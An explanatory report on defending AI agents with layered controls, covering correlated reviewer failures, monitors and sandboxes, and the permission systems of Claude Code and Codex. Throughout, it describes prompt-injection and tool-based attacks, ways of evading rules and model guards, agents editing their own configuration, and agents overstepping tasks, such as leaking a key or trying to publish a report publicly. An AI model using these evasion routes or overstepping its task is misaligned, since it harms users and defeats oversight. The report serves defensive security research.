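The property also doesn't cover plain lies. If a hotel's listing falsely claims that breakfast is free, the claim is relevant to the choice, and a sensible reader who believed it might choose that hotel. Preventing this would require evidence from outside the listing, such as the price on a booking site. An operator can reduce the effect of persuasive wording by giving the model only fixed fields, as Abdelnabi and colleagues' second firewall does with messages from outside agents. Fixed fields such as prices, ratings and distances are enough for a hotel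 search, although they can also be false, but they aren't enough for a paper review, because the agent has to read the paper.

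## Do several layers add up, or fail together?

Layers add up if every attack has to get past all of them, and if an attack that beats one layer is no more likely than others to beat the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that you can then multiply the layers' miss rates to get the share of attacks that succeed. Real defences often fail to meet one or both conditions, and multiplying the rates then makes them look much safer than they are.

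### When miss rates multiply

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If both conditions hold, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

Now suppose that 30% of attacks take a path that only one layer covers. For the support agent, these attacks might use scripts to post customer records to a website, while two of the three layers inspect only emails. The share of attacks that succeed is 0.7 × 0.1³ + 0.3 × 0.1, or 3.07%, and about 98% of those use scripts. A fourth layer for emails would reduce the total only to 3.01%, but a second layer for scripts would reduce it to 0.37%. An attacker who knew about the gap would always use scripts and succeed 10% of the time.

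Shared mistakes cause a different problem. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks, but the second misses 60% of the attacks that the first missed. Together they miss 6%, not 1%. The general formula is:

*P*(both miss) = *P*(first misses) × *P*(second misses, given that the first missed)

A vendor can measure how often its filter misses attacks overall, but the formula requires the filter's miss rate on attacks that got past your other filter. You can measure that only by testing both filters on the same attacks.

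Even if the 0.1% product is correct, it is an average over some mix of attacks. An attacker who finds one text that gets past all three layers can send it again, and the second try has a much higher than 0.1% chance of working.

### Two models often miss the same attacks

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the mistakes shared by controls that inspect an agent's proposed actions. The test used 1,119 actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One control was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for patterns. The others were language models that reviewed the actions.

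| Pair of controls | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Opus missed 59 of the harmful actions. Haiku missed 29 of those 59, but the rules missed only 7. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

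*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

Here *P* is the share of harmful actions that every control missed, and *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two Claude models together are worth about 1.3 layers, and the rules with Opus are worth about 2.1. When Yang repeated the analysis counting a request for human review as a miss, all four reviewers together were worth only 1.65 layers, while the rules with any one reviewer were worth 1.86 to 2.09. Choosing reviewers from different vendors made little difference.

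GPT-5.5 asked for human review of 47 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those requests count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The second rate matters if nobody is available to review the actions.

A control's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other controls. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by 20%, but caught none of the harmful actions that any group of three reviewers had let through. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions, yet for each group it caught two or three that the group had let through.

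Yang tested whether rules and models fail independently and couldn't establish that they do. The developers had also added rules after seeing some of the test cases, which probably made the rules look more effective than they are. On a separate collection, mostly about cloud services and software infrastructure, the rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions. The tests also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the controls, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

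The cause of the models' shared mistakes is also unclear. Some actions may be hard for any reviewer to judge. Yang's estimates of how much this explains range from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on how difficulty and misses are measured.

### Does a second model-based guard help?

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a language model is a weak guard because an attacker can manipulate it in much the same way as the agent. Their example is known-answer detection, in which the harness gives a second model a secret word, the suspicious text and an instruction to repeat the word. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably hijacked it, and the harness rejects the text. But the secret word and the attacker's text are in the same input, so an attacker can get the text classified as safe by writing an injection that makes the model both repeat the word and carry out the injected task.

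Adding more model-based guards gives the attacker more models to fool, but not a different kind of obstacle. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers optimised one attack against the main model and another against its guard, then combined the two to get past both. Tests that attack each guard separately can overlook such combinations. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studies defences against prompts that make a model break its own rules. Because every safeguard receives the same prompt in real use, the paper also tests the prompts developed against one safeguard on all the others.

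Imperfect layers can still reduce losses, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that combining models can improve protection. In the earlier example, the second filter reduces successful attacks by 40%, even though the two filters miss mostly the same attacks. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 17 tries on average to succeed, instead of 10. More tries take the attacker more time and give the company's staff more chances to notice the attack.

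This is a good reason to add a lightweight filter against careless attackers. It is much less reassuring if an attacker can practise against a copy of the system, because failed attempts have few consequences for the attacker and the company never observes them. It also doesn't justify adding filters indefinitely. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) warns that wrapping every part of an agent in defences slows it down and can create a false sense of security that hides real risks.

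### Why the layers need each other

A reference monitor and a sandbox often block different routes to the same harm, so neither backs up the other. Suppose an injection makes the support agent try to email customer records to an attacker and, if that fails, post them with a script. The monitor has to block the email, and the sandbox has to block the script. If each fails 10% of the time independently, the attacker gets the records 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). Without the sandbox, the script always works, so the attacker gets the records even if the monitor blocks every email.

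A monitor in the tool dispatcher receives only the actions that the agent declares. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a malicious tool called `validate_patch` that checks a software patch as advertised, then deletes a file of group password data from the computer. Both the tool call and its result look harmless. Preventing the deletion requires a layer that controls what the tool's code does while it runs.

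*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about complete mediation. If a monitor checks only declared tool calls, the claim that nothing can bypass it rests on an assumption about how the operator has set up the rest of the system. A sandbox can make that assumption true by closing the other paths. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows the monitor to consist of several checkpoints, such as a tool gateway and an egress proxy, as long as together they cover every security-relevant action.

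The sandbox needs the monitor because most agents must have some access that they could misuse. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to start a software project by copying a configuration file from another project, and later to publish the new project on GitHub. The copied file contains a private key, so publishing leaks the key. Adam and colleagues observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku, without any attacker. A sandbox with no network access would prevent the leak but also stop the user from publishing anything, and Adam and colleagues expect that users would soon switch it off.

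The monitor and the sandbox also both depend on configuration that the agent cannot edit. If one settings file lists the monitor's permitted recipients and the sandbox's permitted destinations, an agent that can edit the file can disable both controls in one step, even if they work in very different ways. The Amp attack exploited the same weakness, an agent's ability to edit its own configuration.

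### Delaying a decision until there is more evidence

KAIROS, the system by Hempel and colleagues, puts the monitor at the edge of the sandbox. A coding agent runs in a microVM, and every change to the user's project files and every network request has to pass through the monitor. It makes no difference whether a tool call or a script caused the change. The monitor handles each one as follows:

1. It refuses anything that an explicit rule forbids.
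2. It releases an action if the values that direct it, such as a web address, come from a trusted source and the destination may receive the data.
3. It holds anything else. File changes go into a temporary copy that only the agent can use. A request that changes something elsewhere waits while the agent receives a stand-in response.
4. An action reviewer, or a person, decides whether to release what the monitor has held. The reviewer can't override a refusal.

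Suppose an online guide makes an agent add a script that runs whenever somebody saves a version of the project. Developers often use such scripts, so blocking them all would disrupt ordinary work. KAIROS puts the script in the temporary copy and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves a version, the script runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The monitor blocks the attempt, which gives the reviewer good evidence for discarding the script.

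Ligatti and colleagues used edit automata to study holding actions back, and the same limitation applies here. An agent fetching a web page usually needs the real page before it can continue, so the monitor has to decide at once.

Hempel and colleagues compared KAIROS with other defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
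|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Injection classifier | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

The policy provided nearly all of the security. When the monitor refused every action it would otherwise have held for review, attacks succeeded about as often, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The reviewer therefore helped mainly by letting legitimate work through. In ordinary runs, the policy released 83% of actions without consulting the reviewer.

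KAIROS did less well on harder tests. Against an attacker who rewrote each injection over six rounds, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the reviewer treated the attacker's instructions as the user's. On AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 1.7% of the time, but the agent completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent, because later steps sometimes depended on actions that the monitor was still holding.

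The overhead is modest. The reviewer increased token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack. The file and network controls added about 2 milliseconds per file operation and 1 millisecond per request.

These tests didn't measure how well the sandbox confines an agent. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so Hempel and colleagues replaced the sandbox boundary with an adapter that passed each tool call to the policy, along with the tool's name and arguments. A real KAIROS monitor receives only file operations and network requests, so it can apply fewer specific rules and may have to hold more actions.

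KAIROS also traces data by matching text, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing, so it may not recognise a secret that an agent has encoded before sending. Every request would still have to pass through the boundary, but the monitor might allow one that contains the secret.

### How much should a model decide?

AgentBouncer gives a language model a larger role. It intercepts system calls before the kernel carries them out. Fixed rules settle common cases, such as running a trusted system program. For most others, the model receives the user's task, the tool call and the agent's reason for making it, then judges how necessary and how safe the system call is. The less necessary the call seems, the more certain the model must be that it is safe.

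If the model denies a call, the program gets an ordinary permission error and can often carry on. In the `validate_patch` example, AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent finished its task. A competing system, AgentSentinel, also flagged the deletion as harmful, but it checks events after they happen, so the file was already gone when it stopped the program.

Joos and Pradel built 340 attacks by combining 85 attack goals with four ways of delivering them: prompt injections, malicious tools, harmful scripts already on the computer, and harmful code in the project itself. Without a defence, 338 attacks succeeded. With AgentBouncer, 36 did (10.59%). The agent solved about as many ordinary programming tasks with AgentBouncer (72.94%) as without it (71.47%), but each task took 47 seconds longer and cost an extra $0.0036. That delay matters much less for a coding task that runs unattended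 than for a customer waiting for a chat reply.

AgentBouncer can therefore detect actions that a tool-call monitor would miss, but it still relies on a model's judgement in unfamiliar cases. An injection that has manipulated the agent could also affect the reason the agent gives, and so influence the model that reviews it. AgentBouncer's rules and system-call interception don't have this weakness. In the researchers' setup, untrusted tools run in a separate container and can't switch AgentBouncer off.

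*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that consults a language model much less often. A classifier first examines the structure of the agent's run, including where the values in a tool call came from. A list of allowed actions, which also takes the data's origin into account, resolves some of the remaining cases. A language model judges only the cases that are still ambiguous, which made up 3.1% of decisions on the system's own benchmark. This saves money and limits how often the judge reads an attacker's text. But an attacker might make an action look ambiguous to reach the judge, so the judge's share of ordinary decisions doesn't show how much of the security depends on it.

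KAIROS's arrangement is safer for actions the operator can identify in advance as unacceptable, because an explicit rule can block them and a reviewer fooled by an attacker still can't let them through.

### Checking a tool's code before it runs

The design by Adam and colleagues assumes that a policy already exists and enforces it with code analysis and small sandboxes inside each tool. It does not use a model to decide what a tool may do.

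Code analysis and sandboxing compensate for each other's weaknesses. Suppose a tool writes a file to whatever location the agent specifies. Code analysis can show that the tool writes files and reveal any hidden network connections. It can't tell which file a particular call will write, so on its own it would have to reject even a harmless tool. A sandbox has that information when the tool runs, but the tool's developer might forget to put one around the relevant code.

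Before anyone uses the tool, the analysis lists everything the tool may do to files and the network. It also checks that the developer has wrapped those operations in sandboxes and that the code passes on the settings for each call. When the agent later calls the tool, a policy engine on the user's side compares this list with the policy. If the policy allows the call, the engine sends the tool specific limits, such as permission to write only in the project folder.

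In the case of the key that leaked to GitHub, a suitable policy could let the agent publish code unless it had already copied a file containing a secret. Someone would still have to write that policy or have a model infer it.

The evidence is preliminary. Adam and colleagues tried their prototype on one real tool server, where it correctly verified the use of sandboxes and found some operations that lacked them. The design is meant to guard against mistakes by careless or confused tool developers, not against an attacker who controls the computer running the tool. It also needs a way to prove that the server is running the code that was analyzed.

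### Few researchers test the layers together

Rashidi's survey sorts 39 papers into 17 categories, with five papers on isolation and six on access control. Researchers in both groups test their systems against attackers but almost never compare them with each other's on a shared benchmark. An operator therefore can't tell from these papers which attacks a sandbox would stop but a permission system would miss, or how many would get past both.

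Rashidi found a similar gap between studies of weak rules and studies of isolation. Researchers have shown that most real lists of forbidden commands are easy to bypass, but no isolation paper in the survey retests its own defence when such a list is bypassed. This matters because an operator may install a sandbox to handle the commands that the list fails to stop.

Another gap is that things can change after a check. An attacker might replace a file after a monitor approves it but before the agent uses it. Rashidi points out that attacks on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, can exploit the same weakness. But researchers study the two problems separately, so a defence developed for one may not reach the people working on the other.

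The newer systems fill only part of the gap. Hempel and colleagues compared several kinds of defence, but on simulated tools. They say a proper test of their approach needs a benchmark in which an agent's actions have real effects on a computer. Such a benchmark could run each attack against the monitor alone, the sandbox alone and both together. Researchers would need to record which attacks each control missed, as in Yang's study, because two controls with the same miss rate may miss entirely different attacks.

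## How do today's agents combine the layers?

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex, combine permission rules, a sandbox, an action reviewer and human approval. Codex relies first on its sandbox, and most actions need approval only if they have to cross the sandbox's boundary. Claude Code relies first on rules and an action reviewer, and its sandbox stays off until the user turns it on.

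### Claude Code

New sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the harness checks each proposed action in a fixed order:

1. It applies the permission rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule refers it to the user, and an allow rule lets it run. If several rules match, deny overrides ask, and ask overrides allow.
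2. It approves most actions that only read data, and edits to files in the working folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier.

The harness enforces the rules, but a rule for shell commands matches only the text of the command. Anthropic points out that a rule against `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository, doesn't match `git -C . push`. The reworded command would then go to the classifier, which by default allows pushes to the project's own repository.

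Changes to Claude Code's own settings go to the classifier even if an allow rule covers them. This is weaker protection than having a person make such changes by hand, as NVIDIA advises, because the classifier can be wrong. Companies can also set central rules and have Claude Code ignore the rules that developers write themselves.

The optional sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic says that Claude's file tools and local tool servers run outside it. If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, and in auto mode the classifier decides. An allow rule for that command also approves the rerun, so a user who wrote the rule with the sandbox in mind may have permitted more than they meant to. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. Users can change both behaviours in the settings. Anthropic considers this sandbox insufficient on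 its own for unattended work and suggests running it inside a container or virtual machine.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason, usually just the name of the rule, and can look for another way. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If an automated run has no user to ask, the action stays blocked and Claude continues with the rest of the task.

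### Codex

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes stricter defaults. Network access is off, and on a user's own computer the operating system usually confines Codex to the current workspace. Commands that stay within these limits run without review.

Codex has to request approval to run a command or edit files outside the sandbox, or to make a blocked network connection. Some calls to other tool servers also need approval. The user answers these requests by default, but can hand them to a reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that this changes only who answers and doesn't widen the sandbox. Still, an approved command can run outside the sandbox, so a mistaken approval can let a harmful command run without that protection.

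When the reviewer denies an action, Codex receives the reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It must find a safer method or ask the user. The harness stops the current turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a single retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
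|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off by default | On by default, with no network access |
| Default reviewer | The classifier | The user |
| Actions that need review | Most actions other than reads and edits in the working folder | Mainly actions that cross the sandbox's boundary |
| Tool results in the model reviewer's input | No | Yes |
| After repeated denials | The user gets the requests | The turn stops |

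With Codex's defaults, the sandbox stops the script that adds up refunds from secretly posting customer records to a website, even if nobody has noticed the problem. Claude Code's defaults don't confine the script once it starts, so the classifier has to detect the danger beforehand.

### Is an action reviewer a monitor or a filter?

An action reviewer intercepts calls as a reference monitor does, but judges them as a content filter does. The harness holds each call until the reviewer gives a verdict, so the agent can't simply skip the review. But the verdict comes from a language model reading text, and nobody can verify that the model will always decide correctly. The reviewer therefore fails Anderson's third requirement, however carefully the developer builds the software around the model.

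Unlike an ordinary filter, a reviewer has access to the user's request. A force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, may be a disaster or exactly what the user wanted. Anthropic has the classifier block it unless the user has named the specific branch. "You can force-push" isn't enough, and an approval normally covers only one action.

The classifier also applies limits stated in the conversation, such as "don't push", even when its default rules would allow the action. It rereads the conversation at every check instead of storing these limits as rules, so a limit is lost if the harness shortens a long conversation and drops the message containing it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

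Because a reviewer can consider the request, it can limit the risk of authorised actions that nobody wanted, which a rule-based monitor cannot detect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

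The two companies disagree about what a reviewer should read. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most tool calls. The harness removes tool results, so an injection on a web page can't reach the classifier directly, although it may still influence the calls that Claude proposes. A separate filter scans tool results for injections before Claude reads them.

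Removing the results also removes useful evidence. Claude Code recovers some of it by checking for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passing the answer to the classifier. In other cases, the classifier blocks what it can't interpret. For example, if a command deletes a folder whose name is in a variable, and the variable's value isn't in the conversation, Claude has to write out the full path first.

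OpenAI's reviewer receives the user's messages and relevant tool results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts. This access should help the reviewer understand unusual requests, but it also exposes it to the attacker's text.

### Error rates and intended use

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of user-approved requests from OpenAI's own traffic. In tests on synthetic dangerous actions, it caught 90.3% of those in which an agent exceeded its task and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. The 99.3% figure covers running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional misses too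 minor to block.

Anthropic's classifier missed 12% of attacks in a collection that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped build. After Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public, it missed 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never received, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic warns that the attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use. The two companies used different tests, so these figures can't show which reviewer is better.

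Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to compare the products on 72 prompt injections, with ten attempts at each:

| Agent | Without permission checks | With the action reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent models | 0.09% average attack success | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% attack success | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without the classifier, so this test provides very little evidence about how well the classifier works. In Codex, the mode without permission checks also has no sandbox, so some of the improvement may come from the sandbox rather than the reviewer. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model and used its own browser tools. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

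Both companies describe their reviewers as a compromise. Anthropic calls auto mode a middle ground between manual review and no guardrails. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees, and they don't claim theirs protects against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or do the damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check.

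### What can a person judge?

A person can know what they wanted and what an action would mean outside the computer. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The rules may permit the vendor and the amount, but renewing would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked for. An employee would recognise this and check with somebody.

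People judge requests less well when they receive many of them. Claude Code's earlier default required approval before every file edit and shell command, and users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. They may read plans more carefully or find more in them to disagree with.

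Anthropic tested the attention of 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than a real developer, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. The decline during a session is better evidence of fatigue, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

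The testers would have added little as a second layer, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If every command had needed approval from both, the share that got through would have fallen from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Fatigue also leads people to turn off controls. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. At OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which covers almost anything a program can do. Claude Code suspends such broad rules in auto mode because they would let commands skip the classifier.

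Human approval is therefore more useful for a few important decisions than for every command. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer what would change, where the data would go and which system the action would affect. For the support agent, "Send Ana's account history to this new address?" is a better question than "Allow email?"

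### Delay, interruptions and refusals

An action reviewer adds some delay and computation, but it spares the user many interruptions. For each action it checks, Claude Code has to send part of the conversation to the classifier and wait for an answer. Reads and ordinary edits skip this step, so the delay mainly affects shell commands and network use.

Trębacz and colleagues use 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI to illustrate how the reviewer reduces interruptions to users. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of the actions. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval, but the reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer method for 4 of the denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other 3.

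Refusals seem more common at Gusto, a payroll company, where about 10% of Claude Code sessions include at least one. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier works without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of the refusals were correct. Anthropic also reports that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose the mode, so they may have been more productive anyway.

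### Browser agents

A browser agent needs different boundaries from a coding agent, because opening a page can expose the agent to an attacker and clicking a button can send data. Claude in Chrome, a browser agent, can use Claude Code's classifier. By default, the classifier allows visits to trusted internal sites and to addresses the user has named. It blocks browser actions that could send page contents, cookies or login details to another site.

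That rule addresses attacks like the one that copied an Operator user's details from one site to another. It doesn't cover harm within a single site, such as an unwanted purchase, so the classifier would have to catch that another way.

Codex needs approval before its browser opens a new site. The action reviewer can give that approval, but requests to control other applications on the computer still go to the user. The Frontier Model Forum describes two further protections that some developers use. An agent can browse while logged out, so it can't reach the user's accounts. Developers can also stop it from automatically opening addresses that aren't publicly indexed, because an attacker could make the agent leak stolen data by putting it in a newly invented address.

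### Default-deny in a company's own agent

A company that builds its own agent can allow only the tool calls that a rule permits. Security specialists from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, call this the most critical design pattern for agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that they suggest Cedar or Open Policy Agent, two systems for writing and enforcing such rules. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, can check tool calls against Cedar policies at a gateway between the agent and its tools.

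For the support agent, a Cedar rule could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
)
when { context.recipient == context.customer_address };
```

The rule permits emails only to the customer's own address, which the harness must take from the database rather than from the model. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, so with only this rule, the agent couldn't run Python or query the database. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode similarly refuses any call that would otherwise need the user's approval.

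### Where the published advice conflicts

The sources disagree about how much a model should decide. The AWS and SANS specialists write that "the model is never the control". The Frontier Model Forum thinks fixed controls alone may limit an agent too much, so developers may want to add classifiers. OpenAI accepts model reviewers for ambiguous cases, but not as the only protection against actions that must never happen automatically. Claude Code's defaults don't meet OpenAI's standard unless the user adds deny rules or another control, such as protection on the repository.

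Recommendations also differ on the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and communication with outsiders. The AWS and SANS specialists advise against giving all three to one component. The Frontier Model Forum suggests prohibiting the combination for higher-risk uses, but warns that this makes agents less useful. OpenAI recommends reviewing and testing risky combinations of tools, such as one that accesses sensitive data and one that sends messages.

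Meta's Agents Rule of Two similarly allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three requires supervision, such as human approval.

The support agent needs all three properties, so a person might have to approve every email, and the company would soon face the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured. The Frontier Model Forum worries that clicking through approvals creates an "illusion of oversight". It suggests narrowing one of the properties instead, for example by restricting email to approved recipients, as the Cedar rule above does.

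The AWS and SANS specialists want a person to check every high-impact action, however confident the system is. This fits the evidence on reviewer fatigue if such actions are rare. OpenAI adds that approving an outgoing message can't undo an earlier improper read, so the agent also needs limits on which records it can open.

Recommendations for emergencies also conflict. The AWS and SANS specialists recommend revoking credentials, blocking egress, disabling tools and restricting data all at once, without waiting for a person to confirm the problem. OpenAI recommends removing the narrowest capability that contains the harm, and limits automatic responses to those the company has approved in advance. Shutting everything down is safer if the attack may have several routes, but a false alarm would stop the whole support desk.

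### Provenance tracking in products

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes full provenance tracking in Claude Code or Codex. Claude Code does use the origin of some information, such as when it trusts the shared repositories a project was connected to at the start of the session but not ones Claude adds later. The classifier also checks whether the user's own message authorised sharing sensitive details with a particular recipient, though a model judges this from the conversation rather than from provenance labels.

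The Frontier Model Forum presents CaMeL, which tracks provenance, as a design pattern and doesn't name a product that uses it. One reason may be that CaMeL makes agents less useful. In Hempel and colleagues' comparison, it more than halved the share of ordinary tasks completed.
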